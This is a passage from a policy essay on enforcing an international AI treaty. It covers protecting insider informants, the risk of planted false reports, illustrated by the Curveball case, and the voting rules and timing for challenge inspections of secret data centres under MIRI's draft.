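A repressive state can read its engineers' messages, stop them from travelling and threaten their relatives. A system that relied on insiders would therefore expose more of an open society's violations than of a repressive rival's. Asylum and protection for relatives would reduce this difference but not remove it. The treaty body could also interview researchers on both sides regularly, so that talking to an inspector would not make anyone look like an informant. MIRI's draft allows such interviews but lets the researcher's home state oversee them. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret project with an official from her own government in the room. Where insiders are unlikely to speak, the treaty would have to rely more on chip records and inspections.

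Domestic reward schemes pay people to help enforce their own country's law, but a payment from abroad can look like a bribe to commit treason. Scher and colleagues say states could pay informants, but warn that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government could use the accusation of treason to discredit an honest report, and negotiators might refuse to sign a treaty that offered such payments.

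The objection is weaker if every member agrees to the payments in advance and the money comes from a common fund. The fund could cover only lost income and relocation, so that informants would not get rich. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in the 1990s, is a partial precedent. With their governments' consent, it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere, but it did not ask them to accuse their governments of anything.

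Reports may also be false. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer and asylum seeker in Germany who was code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made them up. A rival intelligence service could plant a similar story about a secret data centre to get its inspectors into a military base. A violator could also plant reports about its own harmless sites. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a few well-prepared lies could use up many of them.

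The treaty body can protect itself by checking each report against chip and electricity records before it acts. Article X requires credible information before an inspection, and both the country under inspection and the country that requested it must approve the inspectors. The inspectors may pass on only what concerns the treaty. These rules would make a planted report less useful to spies, though inspectors could still learn something by walking through the building.

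### From a report to an inspection

An insider's report seldom justifies sanctions on its own, let alone an attack on a data centre. In February 2003 UN inspectors visited the site where al-Janabi said the laboratories operated and found nothing to support his story. Their findings did not prevent the war, but they show why a treaty body should inspect before it accuses anyone.

MIRI's draft makes challenge inspections too easy to block. They require consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so if either ran the secret project, it could veto the inspection. *Article X*, a version on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about the danger of superintelligence, requires only a majority. A majority of two members is still both of them, so the change would help only after the council had grown.

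The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could copy this, with a council large enough that no country could protect itself. The rule is untested, though, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other openly, or may fear a request against themselves in return. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting its technical staff request an inspection after a credible insider report.

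Under MIRI's draft, a state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. That is long enough to delete logs or send a trained model elsewhere over a network, but not to remove 20,000 chips without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that other members could presume a violation if the state refuses to cooperate, as has happened with nuclear inspections, and the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Members could then impose sanctions for the refusal without first proving what was happening at the site.
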